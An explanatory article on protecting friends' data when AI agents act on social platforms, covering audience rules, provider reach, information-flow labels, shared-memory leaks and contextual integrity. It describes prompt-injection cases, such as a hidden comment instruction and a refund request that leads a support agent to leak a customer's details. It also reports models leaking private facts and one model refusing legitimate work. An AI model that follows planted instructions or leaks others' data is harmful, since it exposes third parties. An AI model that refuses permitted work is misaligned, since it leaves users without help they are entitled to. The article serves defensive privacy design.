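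Liu's method keeps restricted items from reaching the model, so the software doesn't need to recognize secrets in the answer. In a test with 10,000 generated conversation histories, ordinary retrieval put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the contexts it assembled. With the audience rule, none of 200,000 contexts contained one. This result follows from the design, provided that the software correctly identifies everyone present and every route to the data includes the check.

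More surprisingly, the restriction improved retrieval. The system found considerably more of the relevant items that the audience was allowed to see, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the search results. The agent can therefore search a group's overlap well, even if that overlap is small.

### When a path still means something

A path from Chloe to the agent can help determine whether Chloe allows her friends' agents to read her photo at all. It can't show who should learn what is in the photo, because that requires a path that ends at a person.

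When Ana asks a question in private, the path from Chloe to Ana works much as it does when Ana opens the photo herself, as long as the agent uses only Ana's access and answers only her. In a group chat, there has to be a path from Chloe to each member. A scheduled task can also have a principal, the person who set it up, but the platform should check that person's access each time the task runs. If Chloe unfriends Ana in June, a weekly summary that Ana set up in March should stop including Chloe's photos.

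Some tasks aren't requested by any single user, so there is no suitable person whose relationships can determine access. For example, the provider might want to use everyone's posts to improve its recommendations, or write one restaurant guide for all its users from what their friends have said. Ana's path to Ben doesn't justify using his posts for either task, because most of the people who would benefit have no connection to him. The provider could ask Ben for permission directly, but it shouldn't rely on Ana's access.

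*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people besides their users, lists keeping authorization intact from request to final action as an unsolved problem. Until providers can demonstrate that they do this, a platform that can't tell who is asking or who will read the answer should give the agent only what it would show a stranger.

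## How much of a network a shared agent can read

Even if an agent's provider ties every request to the right person and never shows Dev anything that only Ana may see, the provider still receives what the agent reads for both of them. Across all its users, it can obtain everything that at least one of them may open, which is as much as the union rule would allow. Much of this data is about people who don't use the agent, and their number grows much faster than the number of users.

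### One friend is enough

Ben doesn't use the agent, and he shares his posts with his friends. The provider can obtain a post if at least one of those friends has connected the agent. Let p now stand for the share of people who use the agent, and d for the number of Ben's friends. If people adopt the agent independently of one another:

1. A given friend doesn't use it with probability 1 − p.
2. None of the d friends uses it with probability (1 − p)ᵈ.
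3. At least one friend uses it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

The provider needs only one of Ben's friends to use the agent. If Ben has 200 friends and adoption is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 1% adoption, Ben would have two friends who use it on average, and the chance rises to about 87%.

The formula works for any item if d is the number of people besides the owner who may open it:

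| Who may open the item | 0.1% adoption | 1% adoption | 10% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person (a private message) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 close friends | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 200 friends | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 friends of friends | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The agent's access to Ben's post doesn't depend on whether his friends know one another or how many friends they have, because the agent reads the post directly through one of them. To estimate an agent's reach across a whole network, a platform needs only the number of friends each person has.

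An agent's reach also depends on how evenly friendships are distributed. If half of all people have 50 friends and the other half have 350, the average is 200, but an agent with 1% adoption reaches 68% of non-users, compared with 87% if everyone had 200 friends. Reach is lower because the extra friends go to people who were almost certain to be visible anyway.

### Posts and private conversations

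Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age*, studied this problem for any network in which an observer has access to some people's accounts or phones. They call such access a node-based intrusion, whether it comes from a malicious app, loose permissions or a court order. They use two main measures:

- Node observability is the average share of people the observer can see. It includes the people whose accounts the observer has entered and everyone within a set number of steps, or hops, of them.
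- Edge observability is the average share of links the observer can see. With one hop, a link is visible if the observer has access to the person at either end.

For one hop, Radaelli and colleagues prove that node observability depends only on the size of the network, the number of accounts entered and how many friends each person has. Edge observability depends only on the first two. A link is visible if the account at either end is entered, so an observer who enters a share p of accounts sees about 1 − (1 − p)² of all links, or 2% when p is 1%. For someone whose own account is not entered, the observer sees an expected share p of their links.

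These measures suit different kinds of social data. Any one friend can expose a friends-only post because all friends see the same post, but only the other participant can expose a private conversation. At 1% adoption, the provider can probably read Ben's friends-only posts but only about 1% of his private conversations.

Private conversations lose this protection when one provider becomes very popular, as has happened with email. In *Don't Use Gmail*, Hill (2014) describes running a personal mail server so that no big company would have copies of all the mail. A friend who used Gmail pointed out that Google has your email anyway if all your friends use Gmail. Hill checked, and Gizmodo's *Google Has Most of Your Email, Even If You Don’t Use Gmail* reports that Google had delivered 57% of the emails Hill replied to in the previous year.

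### Two hops in a phone network

Radaelli and colleagues also analysed four weeks of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of a phone company. They applied a two-hop rule, modelled on US surveillance policy, under which an investigator with access to Ana's records may also collect the records of everyone she has been in contact with. With access to a random 1% of customers, the investigator could see 32% of the links between customers in a week of data and 46% in a month. A one-hop rule would have exposed 2%.

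The 46% would have been higher if people's contacts didn't know one another. Suppose Ana has ten contacts and each of them has ten, including Ana. The second hop leads to 90 new people if their contacts don't overlap, but to nobody new if Ana and her contacts all call one another and nobody else. Network researchers call this overlap clustering. The phone network was far more clustered than a simulated network with similar hubs (people with a very large number of contacts), and a smaller share of its links was visible.

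Clustering may protect people less when the rule reaches further. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the study, also counts the records of contacts' contacts under the two-hop rule. With those records included, access to 0.01% of customers exposed 18.6% of links, and the phone network was about as exposed as the simulated network with hubs.

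If a platform lets people see their friends' friend lists, an agent gets the original two-hop view, because Ana's agent can record every link that involves one of her friends. Clustering would give little protection. If Ben and Dev each have 200 friends and none in common, 400 people (including the two of them) could expose their friendship, and at 1% adoption there is a 98% chance that at least one of them uses the agent. If they have 150 friends in common, 250 people could expose it, and the chance is still 92%. The phone customers averaged fewer than nine contacts each, so the 46% is probably far too low for a social platform with open friend lists.

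### A check against Facebook

Houssiau and colleagues tested the one-hop formula on the Cambridge Analytica case. They calculated that the app should have reached 68.0 million US profiles, based on the number of people who installed it and an estimate of how many friends Facebook users had. Facebook reported 70.6 million.

The result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the estimated numbers of friends. *Cambridge Analytica is only the beginning*, a 2018 Imperial College London post by the same research group, used friend counts from 2011 and got 46.6 million. It presented this as confirmation of press reports at the time, which put the total between 30 and 50 million. The later calculation raised the friend counts to match the average for 2014, when the app was collecting data. The correction is sensible, but a model that has seemed to confirm two such different totals is better for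 rough estimates than precise ones. Houssiau and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only one case to compare it with.

### When friends adopt together

The formula assumes that adopters are scattered at random, but people often start using an app because their friends do. Symeonidis and colleagues simulated both patterns on networks of a million people with an average of 200 friends each. In one version, everyone was equally likely to install an app. In the other, people were more likely to install it if more of their friends had.

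In a highly clustered network, installing the app because friends had done so clearly reduced the app's reach, since each new user mostly exposed people whom other users had already exposed. In a network with hubs, it slightly increased reach, because people with many friends became more likely to install the app. Real social networks have both features, so the net effect is uncertain.

The effect of clustering can be large. Suppose Ben's 200 friends form ten groups of 20, and 1% of people overall use the agent:

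- If users are scattered at random, the chance that Ben is visible is 87%.
- If the agent has spread to a tenth of all groups, and a tenth of the people in those groups use it, the chance is 60%.
- If everyone in 1% of groups uses it and nobody else does, the chance is 10%.

Even in the last case, the chance rises to 97% once 30% of groups have adopted the agent. When friends adopt together, this can greatly delay when a provider can reach almost everyone, but it doesn't prevent it.

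Other simplifications make the formula's estimates too low. The agent can learn about Ben from people who aren't his friends on the platform. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect information about several people, cites evidence that users often expose such information in their conversations with models. The provider may also still hold data from former users. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete chats or memories, which may contain data from it. If 1% of people use an agent now but 3% have used it at some point, and the provider has kept what it read for all of them, the chance for someone with 200 friends is 99.8%.

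### Visible doesn't mean fully readable

A provider may know very little about someone who counts as visible. When users import their phone contacts, OpenAI receives the phone numbers in coded form, including those of people who have never used its services, but not the contacts' names or email addresses. If Ana uploaded Ben's number, Ben would be visible to OpenAI only as a code linked to her account.

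An agent also doesn't necessarily read everything it is allowed to. OpenAI says that connecting a personal Google account to ChatGPT doesn't automatically create an index of the account's contents, and that ChatGPT accesses the information it needs for a user's requests. If Ana asks about one dinner invitation, the agent might fetch three emails from a mailbox of 10,000. The formula gives the chance that the provider could obtain something about Ben, so the chance that it has done so through his friends' accounts is no higher.

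Storing each user's data separately is another important limit on what a shared agent can read. Suppose Ben has told Ana in a private message that he is ill and told Dev that he is looking for a new job. If the provider keeps one store for all its users, it can combine both facts in one profile of Ben. If each user has a separate store and no software can search them together, each fact stays in the store of the friend he told. The provider also can't map the whole network from its users' friend lists.

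Separate storage protects friends-only posts much less, because any one friend's store can contain all of them. Ana's store still holds the same posts of Ben's when Dev's data is kept elsewhere. The separation also has to restrict the provider. Separate virtual computers like Muse's stop one user's agent from reaching another's data, but the company that controls them could later decide to combine the data, or a court could order it to. Encryption with keys that only the users hold would be stronger, although a model running on the provider's servers still needs readable text while it works.

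### What "my friends' agents" comes to mean

Ben might let his friends' agents read his posts because he trusts his friends. If only a few people use a particular agent, this setting may never expose his posts to the agent's provider. Once the agent is widely used, almost everyone has a friend who uses it, so "readable by agents my friends use" means almost the same as "readable by the provider". Ben then has to decide whether he trusts the provider, and the platform should ask him about it by name.

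A single setting for all agents would make this worse. If ten companies each have an agent that 0.5% of users adopt, each agent has a 63% chance of having access to the posts of someone with 200 friends. On average, about six of the ten agents could read Ben's posts, and he may not have heard of any of them.

The platform can warn him without relying on the formula. It knows which users have connected each agent and who those users' friends are, so it can count the exposed non-users exactly, whatever the pattern of adoption. Houssiau and colleagues intended their measures for this kind of assessment, since European data-protection guidance calls for considering how many people a data collection affects and whether it intrudes on people other than its subjects. A platform could include the count in its app review and repeat it as an agent gains users.

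Limiting the number of friends people can have would barely reduce exposure. In Houssiau and colleagues' Facebook model, a cap of 500 would affect 17% of users but lower the share of profiles exposed only from 33% to 31%.

*Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2020) tested a more promising setting, which shares a person's data only with friends who block third-party apps. The simulation used real Facebook friendship networks and assumed that a third of people care about privacy and that an observer can infer things about people two steps away. Without the setting, an observer with direct access to 1% of the least protected accounts could learn about at least 90% of people. When all the privacy-minded people adopted it, close to half of all accounts were out of the observer's reach, including some whose owners hadn't adopted it. Everyone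 who used the setting would have been safe from an observer who could see only one step away.

The setting has a serious social drawback, because Ben would have to hide his posts from Ana herself if she used any third-party app. A rule that refuses only her agent would be much less disruptive for him, provided the platform can recognize the agent. Lovato and colleagues also found that people's privacy settings on one platform did little to protect them if the observer could follow them to another where their settings were weaker. An agent connected to several of Ana's accounts could follow people across platforms in the same way.

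Narrow grants reduce an agent's reach without Ben having to hide anything from his friends. Suppose 1% of people use the agent, but it can read a friend's posts only when a task requires them. If only one user in twenty gives it a task that requires Ben's posts in a given year, the effective value of p falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance that the provider receives any of his posts that year falls from 87% to about 10%. If every user asks for a weekly summary of what all their friends have posted, the chance returns to 87%.

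## What happens to data after the agent has read it

Suppose Chloe's photo shows her in a hospital bed. Ana asks her agent how Chloe is doing, and the agent fetches the photo. The platform finds the path from Chloe to Ana and correctly allows the read. An hour later, Ana asks the agent to tell Dev that Saturday's dinner is off, and the agent adds that Chloe is in hospital. The platform did not check for a path from Chloe to Dev, because it runs that check only when the agent fetches data, and the agent fetched nothing when it wrote to Dev.

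Information-flow control covers data after the agent has read it. It usually attaches a label to the data, such as a list of the people who may see it, and keeps the label attached while software copies or processes the data. Before anything leaves the system, a check compares the label with the destination. Here the label on the text about Chloe would list Chloe and Ana, so the check would stop the message to Dev.

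### Correct steps that add up to a leak

The blog post *How ReBAC can Limit the Blast Radius of Agent Composition Flaws* describes a similar leak in a customer-support system with two agents. An attacker asks for a $2,400 refund on the account of a customer called Alice. The support agent isn't allowed to see financial records, so it passes the request to an operations agent that is. The operations agent looks up Alice's record and writes its findings, including her personal details, to a shared store. The support agent reads the findings and replies to the attacker with Alice's address and account balance.

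Both agents stay within their permissions. In the post's main version, the attacker hides an instruction in the refund request, but a smaller leak can happen without any hidden instruction. For example, the support agent might mention Alice's email address to confirm where the refund will go.

The post's remedy is to give permissions to tasks instead of agents. The support agent's task then has no "reader" edge to the operations agent's findings, so the system refuses the read. This works in the post's demonstration with scripted agents, but the support agent can send only a generic reply. The post acknowledges that most real systems need some of the data to flow back. A relationship check allows or refuses the whole note, even if the support agent needs only the words "refund approved".

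### The Kevin Bacon attack

In *Keeping Information Safe from Social Networking Apps*, Viswanath, Kıcıman and Saroiu (2012) identified a way to do this deliberately across a whole social network. They called it the Kevin Bacon attack, presumably after the game of linking actors to Bacon through shared films.

They assumed that a trusted service hosts each app and lets it pass a user's data only to that user's friends. The app's developer wants the data but can't take it off the servers. However, the developer can open an ordinary account. Suppose all four people in the running example use the app:

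1. Ana's copy of the app reads Chloe's photo, because Ana is Chloe's friend.
2. It saves the photo among Ana's own data and shares it with Ana's friends.
3. Ben's copy of the app reads it there and shares it with Ben's friends.
4. Dev's copy reads it and passes it on. If the developer is one of Dev's friends, the photo has arrived.

Every transfer is between friends, so every step obeys the friends-only rule. The rule still fails because each copy gets a new owner. The service measures the relationship from Ana after step 2 and from Ben after step 3, so Chloe's policy no longer has any effect.

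Viswanath and colleagues stop users' apps from forwarding anything a friend has shared by splitting each user's copy of the app into two parts that run separately. Only the first can read friends' data, and only the second can save or share anything. Both can display information on the user's screen. The code in the browser handles data from both parts, so developers have to write it in a special language that lets software check before the code runs that friends' data can't reach the sharing part.

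The protection requires a moderate amount of extra code. A small quiz app took 451 lines with it and 260 without. The researchers examined 50 popular Facebook apps and found that 76% of those they could analyse would fit the design. The others gave data directly to strangers, as dating apps do, or sent it to outside services such as maps.

An AI agent would fit less well. The reading part could go through Ben's posts and show Ana some ideas for his birthday present. It couldn't order a present, save a note for next year, ask Dev to share the cost or even reply to Ben about his own post, because each would use a friend's data. Ana would have to do these things herself, which is inconvenient but gives her a chance to consider what she is revealing.

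The design does let developers obtain statistics through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one person's data barely affects the result. In a test on records from a Facebook game, with a moderate privacy setting, daily counts were off by an average of 0.09%. The error rose to 7.3% for half-hour counts, because each covered fewer events. An agent's provider could use this method to count how many users recommend a restaurant. The method can't help choose Ben's present, because it hides what any one person contributed.

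### xBook's labels

The 2012 design grew out of *xBook*, an earlier system that Singh, Bhola and Lee built to host social apps. xBook divides each app into components and controls what each one can read and whom it can contact. In a horoscope app, one component downloads horoscopes for every star sign but has no access to user data. Another reads the user's birthday and picks the right horoscope but has no outside contact. Before installing an app, the user sees a list of the data it will send out and the recipients.

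xBook also labels data with its owners and the readers each owner accepts. Data with label L₁ may move to a place with label L₂ only if

O(L₁) ⊆ O(L₂) and, for every owner o in O(L₁), R(L₂, o) ⊆ R(L₁, o).

O(L) is the set of owners, and R(L, o) is the set of readers that owner o accepts. The destination must keep every owner's restrictions and can't add readers.

Such labels would stop the Kevin Bacon attack at step 3 if they were applied to individual items, because Ana's copy of the photo would still have Chloe as an owner, and Ben isn't one of Chloe's readers. Ana's app could save the photo for her without letting Ben's app read it, whereas the 2012 design forbids saving it at all. Viswanath and colleagues chose the simpler split partly because detailed tracking burdens programmers and slows software. In xBook's two sample apps, label checks accounted for only 3% to 4% of response time,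 but xBook tracks whole components and database entries, which takes less work than following each piece of text.

xBook can't protect data that an app has to send elsewhere. A map service needs the address it is supposed to show, so xBook can only tell the user about the transfer and ask for approval. An agent whose model runs on its provider's servers has the same problem on a larger scale, because it sends the provider everything it reads. Singh and colleagues also concede that an app could leak small amounts of data through covert channels, such as the timing of its messages.

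### A shared memory needs no chain

The Kevin Bacon attack requires a malicious developer and a series of friends who all use the app. If an agent keeps one memory for all its users, information from Chloe's photo can reach Dev without either. In Ana's session, the agent reads the photo and saves a note that Chloe is in hospital. When Dev asks who could help him move house, the agent searches its memory and finds the note. Chloe and Dev are three friendships apart, but the information has moved from Ana's session to Dev's in one step.

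*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent used by a research group. The agent helps one scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the methods that work best in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarize the playbook and reveal the first scientist's unpublished work. This can happen because the agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot separate what is safe to share from what is sensitive.

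Adding access rules to a shared memory helps only if every route to the data applies them. In tests from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, semantic search returned forbidden records in 43.9% of the 164 cases where it should have returned none. It also missed permitted records in 14.3% of 28 cases.

The software that writes to the memory also needs to identify what is private, and people differ on this. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this with simulated users, each given a set of personal facts with privacy labels based on individual answers to a real survey. The same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another, so a rule that treated every health fact as secret and every hobby as public would be wrong for some users. The test hides the facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application, and measures whether they reach another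 user's memory.

The audience rule would prevent Dev from seeing the note about Chloe if the note recorded who was present when the agent learned the information. Summaries often lack such a record. In Liu's system, a summary about a person may combine facts from several conversations without showing which conversation each fact came from. The system therefore withholds these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner, even when they are harmless.

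### Who may read a summary

Summaries, profiles and inferences are derived data, which software produces from other items. If those items have different policies, the system needs a rule for the result. Under the strict rule, the result inherits the restrictions of every source. Only Ben, Ana and Dev may read Ben's post, and only Chloe and Ana may see Chloe's photo. Only Ana may therefore read a summary of both, and Ben can't read it even though it contains his own news.

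With a language model, the strict rule has to cover everything in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that tracking labels precisely through a model is an open problem, so for now a system can only assume that every input affected the output. *SPA* (2026), a system that applies this rule, also takes into account the circumstances in which the model ran. Suppose the agent cancels a restaurant booking only because the photo shows Chloe in hospital. The cancellation contains nothing about her, but it depends on the photo and so carries her restrictions.

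This soon leaves the agent with little it can share, because each added source reduces the number of people allowed to see the result, much as each new member of a group chat reduces the data the agent may use. If each of Ana's 190 friends is friends with 30% of the others, a summary based on five friends' posts would be visible to fewer than one of her other friends on average. The restrictions also build up during a conversation. Once the agent has read Chloe's photo, everything it writes from the same context inherits her restrictions, even text unrelated to the photo.

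Security researchers call this build-up label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how it spreads when several agents share a task, without using a language model. Each task was a network of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Once an agent received sensitive data from a tool or another agent, it stayed marked as sensitive for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran while the agent was marked as sensitive.

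Direct connections between agents reduced the spread because data passed through fewer intermediaries. The correlation between the density of connections and the measured loss was −0.96. Adding agents also helped, but it could multiply the connections that someone had to monitor. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents helped too. For Ana's agent, this suggests reading Chloe's photo in a context that handles nothing else. But even the best arrangement in the simulation didn't prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

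A system can sometimes remove restrictions that a response inherited from data it didn't use. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that finds which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If Chloe's photo had nothing to do with the remark about the weather, the new response no longer carries her restrictions. The restrictions remain if the photo did influence the response.

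Another idea, from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, is to estimate how much information the output contains about each source. If Chloe writes a long message about her week and the agent tells the group only "Saturday", it reveals at most about 2.8 bits of information (log₂ 7), because there are seven possible days. A system could allow such small releases automatically. But even a single bit can be very sensitive, such as the answer to "Is Chloe pregnant?"

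### When a combination reveals more than its parts

The strict rule can also be too weak. If Dev may read all of Ben's posts, the rule lets him read a summary of them that reveals an illness Ben never mentioned.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this aggregation inference. It is one of three parts of what the paper calls authorization propagation, the problem of keeping access rules intact while agents retrieve data, pass work to one another and combine the results. The other two parts are delegation and permissions that change during a task. All three can arise without prompt injection.

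The paper treats aggregation inference as the question of whether a user who may read items d₁ to dⱼ may also read r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ), the result of combining them with a function f. When f is a language model, nobody has a formal description of what it does, and the agent may choose the items as it works. The paper cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into harmless-looking parts that together violate a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

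Three of the paper's seven requirements for a secure system deal with derived data: rules about which items an agent may combine, a record of the whole task, and a way to find every result that drew on an unauthorized read. If the agent should never have read Chloe's photo, the provider could use the record to find the notes and summaries based on it. But someone has to write the rules about combinations, and nobody can list every set of posts that might reveal an illness. The paper acknowledges that the general problem is unsolved.

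The paper's evidence comes from three faults in a business AI platform. In the first, the platform failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave the session wider access. In the second, it reported that it had made such a connection when it hadn't. In the third, it couldn't prove that an add-on was running genuine code. The platform's engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail when the connection failed. These cases support the claim that ordinary faults can widen access without an attacker, but none involves an agent drawing a forbidden conclusion from permitted data.

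### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A prompt injection can make an agent disclose data it was allowed to read. Suppose Ana's agent has read Chloe's photo and then reads a comment under Ben's post containing instructions to include recent news about Ana's friends in a reply. Ana may read Chloe's photo and may reply to Ben's post, so both permission checks pass. If the agent follows the instructions, everyone who can see the replies learns that Chloe is in hospital.

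The agent drafted the reply with Chloe's photo in its context, so under a flow rule only Chloe and Ana may see the reply, and the system blocks it from appearing under Ben's post. This works even if the comment isn't identified as an attack, and the same check would stop an agent that made the mistake without any prompting.

### Contextual integrity

A label can list permitted readers, but people also care why someone receives information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, a theory that judges whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, use the five parts of a flow that researchers derived from the theory. Here they are for two requests, supposing that Dev sells insurance:

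| Part of the flow | Booking a dinner | Pricing an insurance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, through her agent | Dev's agent |
| Subject | Chloe | Ben |
| Recipient | the restaurant | Dev, as a seller of insurance |
| Type of information | a nut allergy | a summary of his posts about health |
| Terms of transfer | the kitchen needs it to cook safely | Ben posted the news for friends |

A relationship check gets both of these wrong. It blocks disclosure to the restaurant, which isn't Chloe's friend, and it gives Dev the summary because he is Ben's friend. Contextual integrity supports the first flow and rejects the second. It also separates the subject of the data from its owner, so Ben's interests count when he appears in a photo that Chloe uploaded.

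The theory works better as a supplement than as a replacement. It doesn't provide a list of norms, and reasonable people can disagree about whether Ana may mention Chloe's illness to a mutual friend. In an AI agent, the language model often makes that decision.

### How well models follow such norms

Ebead and colleagues tested this by having language models play both people in a conversation. One held private information, such as a bank account number or home address, and the other tried to obtain it. The main experiments used 36 scenarios of four kinds. This is how Gemini 2.5 Flash did with its standard settings:

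| Does the activity require the information? | Who asks for it | Right response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | someone with no relevant role | withhold | always withheld |
| no | someone who handles such data in another job | withhold | mostly withheld |
| yes | someone who isn't entitled to it | withhold | leaked more often |
| yes | the rightful recipient | share | always shared |

In an example of the third kind, a student needed to give a college's billing office a bank account number to receive a refund. A fellow student asked for the number instead and got it. All four models in the comparison leaked information in scenarios of this kind. They seem to have given too much weight to the real need for sharing the information and too little to who would receive it. A relationship or role check could catch this mistake because it tests who is asking.

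The models were role-playing as people rather than acting as assistants, and newer models may do better. The scenarios also differed in more than the need and the recipient, so the results can't show precisely what caused the leaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part, even in a scenario where a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details. This caution prevents leaks but would make an assistant much less useful.

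CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, is closer to a personal agent's situation. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the benchmark gives a model a memory full of facts about an invented user, then asks it to do tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. The benchmark labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task.

On this benchmark, leaks add up as a model does more tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts at least once after 48 tasks. An earlier training method reduced this to about 21%, and the paper's own method kept it below 5%. However, *Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful can make it bring up private facts where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider would therefore need to repeat its privacy tests after every update,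 even one that had nothing to do with privacy.

### Answering a question instead of handing over the data

Another approach is to give the agent less data that it could misuse. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that people keep their data in stores they control and let other people's agents send questions. Ben's software would check Ana's relationship to him and her stated purpose, then look for the smallest set of facts he permits that answers her question. The system is federated, meaning no central service holds everyone's data.

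For the birthday present, Ana's agent might receive "Ben has taken up climbing and has no helmet" instead of a year of posts. The first answer is always text, with references to its sources. If Ana's agent requests the original photo or document, Ben has to approve that item separately.

In the paper's medical example, a heart specialist asks whether a patient's drugs might interact. The patient's record contains ten relevant facts. The rules block three, including a psychiatric diagnosis, and the system releases six of the other seven. It withholds the patient's heart condition because the specialist didn't ask for it, although the condition is the reason for one of the prescriptions and the specialist may well need to know about it. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this example to show that the smallest answer isn't always good enough. Similarly, an agent that knew about Ben's climbing but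 not his injured shoulder might choose a poor present.

Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers also acknowledge that a permitted fact can reveal a forbidden one, as when a person's medication reveals their diagnosis, and that nobody can take back an answer once the other agent has it. The system can verify Ana's identity, but it relies on her stated purpose without being able to verify it.

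### Model judgement and enforced rules

Flow rules are reliable but crude. They would stop Ana's agent from telling the restaurant about Chloe's allergy, even though a model could easily judge that the restaurant should be told. But other people can influence a model's judgement. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a defence that gave a model a strict procedure for obtaining consent before it shared private data. The attacks that the defence's developers had found leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. Shim and colleagues designed requests that didn't look like requests for information, so the model often never started the procedure, and these leaked 43.8% to 75.6%.

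The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the model. It labels records by source and checks every attempt to write or share something. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent still completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal does use a language model to judge whether a draft reveals a protected record, but that model can't see the conversation, and the agent can't skip the check. The tests didn't include hidden instructions like those in the comment under Ben's post.

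Even Li and colleagues, who want more judgement in access decisions, would leave that judgement to a separate component, because the agent's main model can be manipulated and is also handling the task.

A sensible design lets the model withhold any information but does not let it release anything the flow rules forbid. If the agent wrongly withholds a summary of Ben's health from Dev, the mistake only inconveniences Dev. If it tries to tell the restaurant about Chloe's allergy, the system can show Ana the exact sentence and ask her to approve it. Chloe still has no say, but Ana could have told the restaurant herself. These approval requests need to be rare, or Ana will start approving them without reading them.

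With a third-party agent, the platform can't enforce any of this after it sends the data. It could label Chloe's photo and require the provider to keep the label on every note and summary, but it would have to trust the provider to do so. It could test for leaks between users by putting invented facts on test accounts that only one user can see, then asking the agent about them as another user. A leak would show that the provider had broken the rule, but finding no leak would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the provider could still be using the data in ways that never appear in an answer.
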